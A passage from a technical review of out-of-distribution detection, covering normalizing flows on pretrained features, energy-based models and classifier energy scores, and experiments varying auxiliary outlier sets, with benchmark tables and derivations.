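Class labels help Glow somewhat. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a version with a separate Gaussian in the latent space for each class and treated images from other classes as additional outliers. This raised the last-scale score for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to 67.0%. The best version with labels averaged 94.6% for CIFAR-10 and 80.8% for CIFAR-100 across SVHN, LSUN and the other CIFAR dataset. The classifiers of Hendrycks and colleagues averaged 96.4% and 82.0% on the same tasks.

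### Flows on pretrained features

Schmier and colleagues applied the signed loss to a flow on MoCo features, with ImageNet as the auxiliary set. They compared it with an ordinary flow, a ratio of two flows, and a flow fine-tuned with the margin loss, all on the same features. They also tested a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an image by its distance to the closest in-distribution training images and uses no auxiliary outliers.

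| In-distribution data, test outliers | Ordinary flow | Ratio of flows | Margin loss | Signed loss | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 82.9% | 84.7% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 65.4% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10, celebrity faces | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Faces of one gender, the other gender | 81.3% | 81.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% | 78.2% |

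The signed loss raised the SVHN score by 25 points over the ordinary flow. But the nearest-neighbour detector came within a point of that score without training on outliers. The features already separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, but the density the ordinary flow fitted to them did not use this separation well. On these three tests with CIFAR-10, the penalty brought the flow to roughly the level of a much simpler detector.

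The margin loss did not improve the SVHN score, although it had added at least 60 points on pixels. Schmier and colleagues do not explain the difference. Short fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole reason, because two epochs of fine-tuning with the signed loss reached 84.7%.

The results on faces are the best evidence in these experiments that the penalty can help with outliers that don't resemble the auxiliary set. Schmier and colleagues say that ImageNet contains no close-up pictures of human faces, yet the signed loss was 4 points better than the ordinary flow and 7 points better than nearest neighbours. The evidence is modest because there were only two tasks (training on women or on men) and the standard deviation was 2.1 points.

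In the one-class tests, the flow trains on one CIFAR-10 class and the other nine are the outliers. Over the ten classes, the ordinary flow averaged 95.2%, the ratio 95.4%, nearest neighbours 95.6% and the signed loss 96.5%. Over planes, cars, birds, cats and deer, the ordinary flow averaged 93.9%, fine-tuning with the margin loss 95.0%, training with the signed loss throughout 95.4% and fine-tuning with the signed loss 95.9%.

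Most of the remaining errors were between similar animals. A flow trained on deer scored 70.5% against horses, and one trained on cats scored 72.3% against dogs. Almost every comparison between an animal and a vehicle scored above 97%.

The published results for the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 probably overstate the penalty's benefit. The means are 93.0% for the ordinary flow and 95.0% for the signed loss, but the ordinary flow's scores for the first ten superclasses alternate exactly between 91.7% and 92.7%, which looks like a copying error. On the other ten, the averages are 93.7% and 94.5%, a gain of less than one point. The version fine-tuned with the signed loss averaged 95.1% on those ten.

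### How much the features contribute

Schmier and colleagues also ran standard detectors directly on pixels. In the one-class tests on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours fell from 95.6% on features to 59.1% on pixels, and a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of density on each training image, fell from 94.7% to 54.3%. These drops are far larger than any difference between the penalised and unpenalised flows on the same tests.

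How features are prepared can matter as much as a penalty. Schmier and colleagues scaled every feature vector to the same length, because MoCo's training ignores length. This raised the nearest-neighbour score for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 29.5% to 89.6%. They had also continued training MoCo on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged again, because enlargement artefacts otherwise dominated the features of small images.

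Glow was also trained on pixels rather than features, using images of deer, with horses and other CIFAR-10 classes as outliers. When the auxiliary set didn't contain the kind of outlier used in the test, all three methods (ordinary flow, ratio and signed loss) did worse on pixels than on features, but the signed loss still did best. When horses were both the auxiliary and the test outliers, the signed loss did better on pixels than on features. Deer and horses overlap in the MoCo features, so the feature extractor discards some information that would separate them, but it helps detect kinds of outlier that are missing from the auxiliary set.

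Replacing MoCo features with those from InceptionV3, a classifier, lowered the average score on the faces from 85.3% to 80.7% for the signed loss and from 81.3% to 78.7% for the ordinary flow. The penalty still improved the score, but by 2.0 percentage points instead of 4.0.

Training with auxiliary outliers did not improve results on tabular data. Schmier and colleagues trained a flow on credit card transactions and used fraudulent ones as outliers. They made auxiliary data by shuffling each column separately, which destroys the relations between columns. The ordinary flow and the penalised one both scored 97.5%, while the likelihood ratio scored 41%. Transactions have no equivalent of smooth image patches, so the ordinary likelihood had no obvious fault for the penalty to correct.

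### Work from 2025 and 2026

Research on likelihood from flows continues. Kim and Yoon derived a remedy called SPEM from their argument about entropy and tested it on ten pairs of datasets, which include classic failures and cases where plain likelihood already works. Kim and Yoon report that SPEM gives the expected ordering of likelihoods on all ten pairs. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses a flow on features from an image classifier as its detector. It scales the features to equal length, as Schmier and colleagues do, but trains the flow only on in-distribution data.

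Other recent detectors use auxiliary outliers without a density model. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) detects unfamiliar objects within an image. It trains on in-distribution features and auxiliary outliers to estimate the ratio of their densities directly at each pixel, without computing either density. This avoids mismatches between two separately trained models, which ruined the ratio of Glow to PixelCNN++.

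*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) computes an outlier score for text from a language model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token inside the network. The method can use a limited number of auxiliary outliers, but its headline results use none. It lowered the previous best FPR95 from 27.84% to 4.67% on XSUM, a summarisation dataset, and from 77.08% to 70.37% on WMT15, an English-to-French translation dataset. The WMT15 result shows that detecting unfamiliar text was still far from solved in early 2026, despite near-perfect word-level scores on the Penn Treebank.

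### What the benchmark scores can show

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC even if its density fits the in-distribution data badly. A high AUROC can also overstate how well the detector would work in use. The penalised PixelCNN++ of Hendrycks and colleagues has an AUROC of 90.9% on LSUN scenes and an FPR95 of 43.2%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are such scenes and the rest resemble CIFAR-10. A threshold that catches 95 of the scenes also flags about 4,280 ordinary images, so only about one alarm in 46 is correct.

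The choice of test sets also limits how well an average score predicts performance on new kinds of outlier. Thousands of SVHN images give a precise score for house numbers, but they represent only one kind of outlier. An average over eight test sets therefore has only eight observations, and several of those sets contain photographs similar to the auxiliary images. Schmier and colleagues found that their fine-tuned flow was significantly better than every baseline on the classes of CIFAR-10 and the superclasses of CIFAR-100. They could not apply the same significance test to whole datasets because three dataset pairs were too few.

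Results for classifiers suggest that different test sets could lead to different conclusions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier on most benchmarks whose outliers belong to new classes, but not on MNIST digits, probably because the digits differ so much from natural images. It also made the classifier generalise less well to familiar classes whose appearance had changed, which a benchmark with only new classes would not show.

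## Energy-based models and the source of their negatives

Unlike autoregressive models and flows, an energy-based model does not automatically have a total probability of one. Maximum-likelihood training therefore has to raise the energy of some inputs, called negatives, while it lowers the energy of the data. The negatives are usually samples from the model itself. Using auxiliary outliers instead requires far less computation but changes what the energy measures.

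### Two terms in the likelihood gradient

The log-likelihood of an energy-based model is $-E_\theta(x) - \log Z$, where $Z$ is the integral of $e^{-E_\theta}$ over all inputs. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = -\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x) + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x')\big].$$

The term $-\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)$ lowers the energy of a training example. The expectation comes from $\log Z$ and raises the energy of samples from the model. Without it, training could lower the energy of every input by the same amount forever, which would leave the density unchanged.

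Suppose there are three kinds of input, A, B and C, and 80% of the data are A and 20% are B. If all energies start equal, a third of the model's samples are of each kind. The energy of A then falls at a rate of $0.80 - 0.33 = 0.47$, while that of B rises at 0.13 and that of C at 0.33. As C becomes less probable, fewer samples are of kind C, so its energy rises more slowly. The energies stop changing once the model's probabilities match the data. *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (2016) describes this as training a classifier to separate data from the model's samples, though the two should be hard to tell apart by the end of training.

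Negatives sampled from the model should reflect its mistakes. If a model of CIFAR-10 put much of its probability on smooth pictures, many of its samples would be smooth, and training would raise their energy. But smooth pictures can each have a high density and together have almost no probability, in which case even a perfect sampler would almost never produce one.

### Langevin dynamics and its failures

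Exact sampling from an energy-based model of images is out of reach, so researchers mostly use Langevin dynamics. The sampler starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy, adding a little new noise each time:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\partial E_\theta(x_i)}{\partial x_i} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha).$$

If the step size $\alpha$ shrinks on a suitable schedule, the samples approach the model's distribution as the number of steps goes to infinity. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) explain in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* why this is impractical. With the correct amount of noise, the noise overwhelms the gradient in any step large enough to be useful. They set $\alpha = 2$, for which the correct noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, but used a standard deviation of 0.01 instead. This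 is close to plain descent towards a nearby low-energy image, and they acknowledge that it is no longer a valid sampler.

Each Langevin step takes about as much computation as one training step of a classifier. When Grathwohl and colleagues started new chains for every update, they needed at least 80 steps for stable training, and even those models eventually diverged. They therefore kept 10,000 old samples in a buffer and continued the chains from those, restarting 5% from noise. This reduced the number of steps to 20 but made training less stable. Occasionally an image from the buffer had a much higher energy than the rest, its gradient was orders of magnitude larger, and the model diverged. Clipping gradients or skipping such images either failed or made the model worse. Lowering the learning rate, using more steps, or restarting from a saved model with a different random seed worked.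 In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) found that training with 20 steps always diverged in their experiments, and used 100.

Short chains also miss parts of the input space, and training does not directly raise the energy of inputs that no chain comes near. Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, blame this lack of coverage for the limited detection performance of methods that keep their chains close to the training data.

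### Detection with sampled negatives alone

Sampled negatives weaken the likelihood failure. Grathwohl and colleagues tested IGEBM, Du and Mordatch's 2019 energy-based model of CIFAR-10. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 63% on SVHN, compared with 5% for Glow. On images of a single constant colour, its AUROC was 30% against Glow's 0%, so it still usually assigned these images a higher likelihood than real photographs. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 50%, no better than chance.

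Elflein and colleagues found no consistent advantage for energy-based models over flows when they compared the two on more datasets. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, with in-distribution data as the positive class, and averaged the results over image and tabular tasks. Compared with flows, models trained with Langevin negatives scored 11.9% higher, and models whose negatives came from a separately trained generator scored 4.3% higher. Models trained by score matching, which fits the derivatives of the log-density and uses no negatives, scored 4.3% lower.

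The model with Langevin negatives failed completely on FashionMNIST against MNIST, which the averages don't show. It scored 31.7%, and Glow scored 49.0%. When both test sets have the same size, the lowest possible score is $1 - \ln 2$, or 30.7%, so the energy-based model ranked nearly every digit above nearly every item of clothing. Elflein and colleagues also chose their models by performance on validation outliers, some from the datasets used in the tests, so the scores are more likely too high than too low.

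They give the same explanation that others had given for flows. They made noise images of varying smoothness by averaging random pixels over blocks of different sizes, and the energy-based models gave the smoother images higher likelihood. Models that also learned class labels did not show this preference.

### Real outliers among the negatives

A penalty on auxiliary outliers combines with the likelihood gradient in a simple way. Let $p$ be the in-distribution density and $q$ that of the auxiliary outliers, and give the outliers' log-likelihood a weight $\gamma$ in the loss. Substituting $-E_\theta - \log Z$ for the log-likelihood gives

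$$-\mathbb{E}_p[\log p_\theta] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_p[E_\theta] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_q[E_\theta] + (1-\gamma)\log Z.$$

Training needs samples from the model only to estimate the gradient of $\log Z$. When $\gamma < 1$, a fraction $\gamma$ of the negatives are therefore auxiliary outliers, and the remaining $1-\gamma$ are the model's own samples. When $\gamma = 1$, which gives the signed loss of Schmier and colleagues without its clamp, $\log Z$ cancels and training needs no sampler.

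Replacing model samples with fixed outliers has two drawbacks. The loss no longer constrains the energy outside both datasets, because only model samples could fall there. The push from fixed outliers also doesn't fade as the fit improves, as it does with model samples, so the loss needs a clamp or a margin.

### The energy of a classifier

The best-known loss of this kind fine-tunes an ordinary classifier. A classifier with $K$ classes computes one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax turns them into class probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues observed that adding the same amount to all logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits is free to carry other information. They used it to define an energy:

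$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}.$$

They then trained the network, which they call a joint energy-based model (JEM), to maximize the sum of $\log p(y \mid x)$ and $\log p(x)$. The first term is the usual classification objective, and the second is trained using negatives sampled with Langevin dynamics. Training takes about 36 hours on one GPU.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) applies the same formula to classifiers not trained as density models. The usual score for such a classifier is its softmax confidence, the probability it assigns to the most likely class. The logarithm of this confidence equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have low energy and a large top logit, so the two terms partly cancel, which loses information. In one example from a CIFAR-10 classifier, the confidence was 1.00 for a CIFAR-10 image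 and 0.99 for an SVHN image, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

To widen the gap, Liu and colleagues fine-tune the classifier with auxiliary outliers. They add this margin loss, with weight 0.1, to the classification loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[\max(0,\ E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[\max(0,\ m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big].$$

In-distribution images incur a loss when their energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and outliers incur one when theirs is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The best thresholds for CIFAR-10 were −23 and −5. With these, an in-distribution image at −11.19 contributes $11.81^2 \approx 139$ to the loss and an outlier at −7.11 contributes $2.11^2 \approx 4.5$, so training at first mostly lowers the energy of in-distribution images. Because the terms are squared, the gradient shrinks steadily as an image's energy nears its threshold, which does not happen with the margin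 loss for PixelCNN++.

Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin between the energies of in-distribution and outlier examples. The difference could be stable while the energies kept drifting, and fixed thresholds made training steadier. Fixed thresholds also mean that the loss for an outlier does not depend on a paired in-distribution example.

### Results with and without auxiliary outliers

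Liu and colleagues used a WideResNet classifier and, like Hendrycks and colleagues, took their auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Fine-tuning took ten epochs, or about six minutes. The table gives averages over six test sets. FPR95 here follows the opposite convention from the one used so far. It is the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

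| In-distribution data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 51.0% | 90.9% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.0% | 91.9% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 8.5% | 98.3% | 5.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy margin loss | 3.3% | 98.9% | 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 80.4% | 75.5% | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy, no fine-tuning | 73.6% | 79.6% | 24.04% |
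| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 58.1% | 85.2% | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy margin loss | 47.6% | 88.5% | 24.58% |

Auxiliary outliers account for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Switching from confidence to energy without fine-tuning raises the average AUROC by only one point, and lowers it on SVHN and Textures. The margin loss improves AUROC only slightly over outlier exposure, but it more than halves the number of outliers mistaken for in-distribution data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so these results do not show how much the scores vary between training runs.

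The CIFAR-100 results depend strongly on the test set. On SVHN, the margin loss lowered FPR95 to 29.0%, from 65.9% with outlier exposure. On LSUN photographs, the margin loss gave an FPR95 of 16.0% for crops and 64.8% for shrunken copies. Both sets show scenes from the same collection, so image preparation mattered more than content. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the known classes, showed the opposite pattern, with 91.2% on the crops and 21.2% on the shrunken copies. Training on a very broad auxiliary set therefore did not cover a difference that a simple distance in feature space could detect.

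An independent comparison by Choi, Chung and Jeong (2023), *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-tuning*, supports the ranking of the two losses. It used fine-tuned ResNet-18 classifiers and tested them on a different group of outlier datasets. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 91.6% for the energy without fine-tuning, 95.4% after outlier exposure and 96.8% after the energy margin loss. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 79.8%, 82.0% and 86.1%. Fine-tuning with the margin loss lowered classification accuracy from 93.7% to 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.7% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100. Training from scratch with the margin loss reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy much further, to 65.9%.

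Liu and colleagues also compared their method with generative models. Their figures for Glow and IGEBM match the softmax confidences that Grathwohl and colleagues published, not the likelihoods. The table below uses the likelihoods. CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution data for all models, and Glow is the version that also receives class labels.

| Outlier score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
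| Glow, likelihood | 7% | 51% | 53% |
| IGEBM, likelihood | 63% | 50% | 70% |
| JEM, likelihood | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Classifier energy, no fine-tuning | 91% | 87% | 78% |
| Classifier energy, margin loss | 99% | 94% | 100% |

Only the margin-trained classifier saw auxiliary outliers, which gave it an advantage over the other models. Comparing JEM with the classifier without fine-tuning is more informative, because both learned the class labels and their scores use the same formula. JEM's training also treated the energy as a negative log-density, yet its energy was worse at detecting SVHN by 24 points and CIFAR-100 by 20. The networks differ in other ways, including how they normalise activations, so the density training may not explain the whole gap. However, even within JEM, softmax confidence beat likelihood on all three datasets, and differences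 between networks can't account for that result.

### Whether a classifier's energy is a log-density

Liu and colleagues say that the energy is provably aligned with the density of the inputs. The proof starts by defining a density as $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, but any function with a finite $Z$ defines a density this way. The proof would still have to show that this density resembles that of the training data.

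The classification loss alone cannot establish this. Adding any function $c(x)$ to all the logits changes the energy by $-c(x)$ but leaves the loss unchanged, so classifiers with identical predictions can rank inputs by energy in any order. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of in-distribution data because it raises the logit of the correct class. For a gradient step directly on the logits, this is true whenever the correct class is the most probable one. But the loss contains no term that keeps the energy of other inputs high. Whether it stays high depends on the network, and the AUROC of 91.9% suggests that in practice it often does.

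The margin loss does determine the energy where its two datasets lie, though not as a log-density. At an input with densities $p$ and $q$, the expected loss is $p\,(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + q\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$ for energies between the thresholds. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$E = m_{\text{in}} + (m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})\,\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

A flexible network can reach this value without affecting its classification loss by shifting all logits together. The energy is then a rescaled probability that the input is an auxiliary outlier. In the earlier five-bin example for the positive difference, the optimal energies of the first three bins are −20.0, −15.8 and −12.2. Bin 4, which contains only outliers, can have any energy of −5 or higher, and bin 5, which contains neither kind of data, can have any energy at all. Like the likelihood ratio, this energy does not favor smooth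 images wherever $p$ and $q$ share that preference.

The energies are also too close together to be read literally as unnormalised negative log-probabilities. Glow encodes CIFAR-10 at 3.46 bits per dimension, so there are at most about $2^{10600}$ typical CIFAR-10 images among the $2^{24576}$ possible images. To hold half of the total probability, they would need an energy about 9,700 nats below that of the average possible image. The thresholds of Liu and colleagues are 18 nats apart, and their loss neither penalises nor rewards larger gaps. If all images outside the dataset had an energy of −5, practically every sample from the model would be noise.

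Elflein and colleagues found a more basic problem in energy-based models trained with both a density loss and a classification loss, as in JEM. With more weight on classification, the unnormalised density grew exponentially with distance from the training set. If this growth continued without limit, $Z$ would be infinite and the model would not define a probability density. This cannot happen with images, because pixel values are bounded, but detection of noise and constant images still deteriorated as the weight on classification increased.

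The probabilistic interpretation is much better founded for JEM, because its training accounts for $\log Z$ through the negatives. The training is inexact mainly because the sampler is inexact. JEM's density still has familiar faults. When Grathwohl and colleagues ranked the images JEM generated for CIFAR-10 by density, the top 100 were all cars. Within each class, the images with the highest density had a centred object on a white background, and the images with the lowest density had colourful backgrounds.

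Class labels seem to explain much of these models' success. When Elflein and colleagues added a classification loss to their energy-based models, detection of real outlier datasets improved by 29.6% on average, though it worsened on CIFAR-10 for two of the three training methods. Detection improved by 53.7% when they fitted the energy to features from a trained classifier instead of pixels. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* likewise reports that an energy-based model of classifier features, trained without outliers, matched or beat strong baselines on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

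### Negatives built from the training data

Negatives can also be made by altering in-distribution images, which avoids the need to collect outliers. Yoon and colleagues do this while keeping the link to a density. Their method builds on recovery likelihood, an earlier idea in which the model learns to recover a training image from a noisy copy. The possible originals all lie near the copy, so a Langevin chain has much less space to explore.

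Adding noise to pixels only produces grainy pictures, so Yoon and colleagues add it elsewhere. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code $z = f_e(x)$ and reconstructs the image from it. Adding noise to the code gives $\tilde z$, and decoding $\tilde z$ gives a picture whose colours or shapes have changed. From there, a short Langevin chain over codes and another over pixels produce the negative. Both chains use the energy

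$$\tilde E(x \mid \tilde z) = E_\theta(x) + \frac{\|\tilde z - f_e(x)\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The added term keeps the negative close to the altered picture.

These negatives still depend on the model, so they affect training less as the model improves. Yoon and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true density, training recovers that density for practically any fixed autoencoder. In practice, the choice of autoencoder still affects performance, and they use several at once to get more varied negatives. The proof also assumes correct sampling, which short chains do not provide.

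Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, dispense with sampling. They make negatives with six simple transformations: cutting out a patch, shuffling pieces of the image, rotating it, blurring it, adding noise, and applying a Sobel filter, which keeps only edges. They fine-tune a trained classifier for ten epochs to give the transformed images higher energy than the originals, and test two losses. One is the margin loss of Liu and colleagues. The other is

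$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{E(x_{\text{trans}}) - E(x_{\text{in}})}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function, $\beta$ is 10, and the transformed image comes from a different original than $x_{\text{in}}$.

Wu and colleagues prefer this loss because lowering the energy of in-distribution data does not raise its likelihood if $Z$ grows at the same time, and they found that $Z$ fluctuated widely during fine-tuning. $\log Z$ cancels in the loss's difference of two energies, but this also means the loss cannot control $Z$. If $q$ is the density of the transformed images, the loss is smallest when $E = -\beta \log(p/q)$ plus a constant, so the energy again estimates a likelihood ratio.

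They also prove that an outlier has higher energy than in-distribution images if it is close enough, in feature space, to some transformed image with sufficiently high energy. As in the earlier bound for density models, the energy can change only by a limited amount per unit of distance, so the theorem gives no guarantee for distant outliers. For example, if that limit is 2, and an outlier is 3 units from a transformed image whose energy is 10 higher than an in-distribution image's, then the outlier's energy is at least 4 higher than the in-distribution image's. Wu and colleagues note that trained classifiers may not meet the condition.

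The table shows AUROCs for ResNet-18 classifiers, with averages over six test sets.

| In-distribution data, test outliers | Energy, no fine-tuning | Margin loss | Loss on energy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average | 90.0% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100, average | 80.2% | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 82.0% | 88.5% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 77.4% | 75.2% |

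On CIFAR-10, the losses perform equally well. On CIFAR-100, the new loss is clearly better, and Wu and colleagues credit this to its treatment of $\log Z$. They also used a learning rate ten times higher for the new loss, so the comparison does not isolate the loss's effect. Classification accuracy hardly changed, falling from 95.06% to 94.97% on CIFAR-10 and rising from 77.25% to 77.63% on CIFAR-100.

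The CIFAR-100 classifier became worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues suspect that some transformed CIFAR-100 images overlap with CIFAR-10 images. With the larger ResNet-50, fine-tuning instead raised AUROC from 82.3% to 94.6%.

Separate tests of the transformations on CIFAR-10 show that each helps most with particular outliers. Blurred images raised AUROC on SVHN from 91.8% to 99.8%, the best result of any single transformation, which fits the smoothness of SVHN images. Cut-out patches raised it on MNIST from 94.3% to 99.9%. Noisy images lowered it on both datasets and reduced the average to 88.0%. Rotation had the best average of any single transformation, 95.8%, half a point below the average for all six together.

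Real outliers can still be better negatives if they resemble the test outliers. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, and used MNIST digits as test outliers. AUROC was 89.6% without fine-tuning, 91.4% with CIFAR-10 photographs as auxiliary outliers, 98.6% with transformed KMNIST images, and 99.8% with EMNIST, whose handwriting is similar to MNIST's.

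## Experiments that vary the auxiliary outlier set

The benchmark gains come from large auxiliary sets of varied photographs, but it is unclear from these gains which properties of the sets matter. Several groups kept the training method fixed and varied only the auxiliary outliers' content, number, diversity, and similarity to the in-distribution data. Testing on outliers unlike the auxiliary ones then helps indicate how well the penalty's effect generalizes.

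Most of these experiments trained classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about density models. A classifier can respond to an outlier by changing a few outputs, whereas a density model has to lower a log-likelihood of thousands of nats that depends mostly on local texture. The two may therefore need different numbers of outliers and may generalise from them differently. Schmier and colleagues ran the main ablations on a density model, training flows on MoCo features and repeating some of the tests on pixels.

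### Noisy copies and generated images

The easiest auxiliary outliers to make are in-distribution images with added noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier with them, it quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. The noise was in every auxiliary image and no in-distribution image, so the classifier could minimise the penalty just by recognising noise. A language model can similarly learn to recognise capital letters when only the outlier text contains them.

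Noisy copies can still help when they are used to train a separate reference model for a likelihood ratio. The reference model must fit the noisy images, and detecting the noise alone is not enough to do that.

Generated images are harder to tell apart from real ones. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produced images near the classifier's decision boundary to use as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' code, then fine-tuned the classifier it produced on real images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

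| In-distribution data | Auxiliary outliers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN images | 89.6% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN images, then Tiny Images | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN images | 69.3% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN images, then Tiny Images | 77.9% | 49.0% |

The GAN images added about two points of AUROC and raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10. The real images added another eight or nine points of AUROC. Lee and colleagues had reported better results for their method, but they tuned a separate network for each kind of test outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and tested one network on every kind, which is fairer when the test outliers are unknown in advance. The GAN was also an early one, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a modern image generator could supply.

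### Variety and number of images

Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The average AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding the rest barely changed it. In their main experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with outliers from Tiny Images. If the test sets were similar, ten classes were enough for about 60% of that gain.

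CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, which means ten classes contain 5,000 images and 30 contain 15,000. Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention holding the number of images constant, so the early rise may be partly due to having more images.

Another result from Hendrycks and colleagues suggests that the variety of outlier images matters separately from their number. Their fine-tuning was so short that it often used only about 800,000 images, or 1% of Tiny Images, and cutting this to 50,000 hardly affected detection. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, but detection seems to level off around 85% AUPR with it and reaches about 90% with Tiny Images. This comparison assumes that the 50,000-image result was for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but they do not name the model.

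Another experiment used CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary set for a CIFAR-100 classifier. This hardly improved on using no outliers, so an auxiliary set with 50,000 training images is not necessarily useful. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and was less varied than the in-distribution data.

### Training with a handful of outliers

Later work needed far fewer images. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues trained networks to separate a single class of images from random photographs, then tested them with the other classes of the same dataset as outliers. For the 30-class ImageNet version, the auxiliary photographs came from the larger ImageNet-22K collection, with the standard 1,000 classes removed.

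They compared an ordinary two-class classifier with a hypersphere classifier, which maps an image $x$ to a vector $\phi(x)$ and takes $\exp(-\|\phi(x)\|^2)$ as the probability that the image is in-distribution. The usual logistic loss then becomes

$$\|\phi(x_{\text{in}})\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log\!\left(1 - \exp(-\|\phi(x_{\text{out}})\|^2)\right)$$

for an in-distribution image and an outlier. Training pulls in-distribution images towards the origin and pushes outliers away from it. An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, and one at a squared distance of 3 has a loss of only 0.05. The squared distance is also the outlier score.

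The in-distribution term gathers the familiar images in a small region even without outliers. An ordinary classifier only needs a boundary between its two classes, so an unfamiliar image can easily fall on the in-distribution side. Even so, the ordinary classifier did not need outliers of every kind on photographs.

With 64 random outliers, the ordinary classifier beat the best published average AUROC of 85.7% on the ImageNet test. On CIFAR-10, 128 outliers from Tiny Images made it competitive with the best methods that used no outliers. With all available outliers, its average AUROC rose to 97.7% on ImageNet and 96.1% on CIFAR-10.

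In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) give a higher figure for ImageNet, about 256 outliers, because a newer method had by then raised the best earlier result to 91.6%. They also found that the hypersphere classifier does better with few outliers, but the ordinary classifier overtakes it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on both ImageNet and a dataset of 200 bird species.

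These counts understate how many different images the networks were trained on, because random crops, flips, colour changes and pixel noise turned each outlier into many variants. Every training step used 128 outlier images, with repeats where necessary.

Liznerski and colleagues reduced the auxiliary set to a single image and used an evolutionary search to find the one that gave the best or worst detection for each class. With the best outlier, the hypersphere classifier averaged 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, and the ordinary classifier averaged 69.9% and 75.5%. For the hypersphere classifier, one ideal outlier worked about as well as 32 random ones. The search used the test scores, so a practitioner could not find these images in the same way.

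A badly chosen outlier sharply reduced performance. The worst outlier lowered the hypersphere classifier's average on CIFAR-10 to 43.3%, which is below chance and well below the 64.8% published for a closely related method without outliers. The ordinary classifier fell to 26.3% on the ten ImageNet classes.

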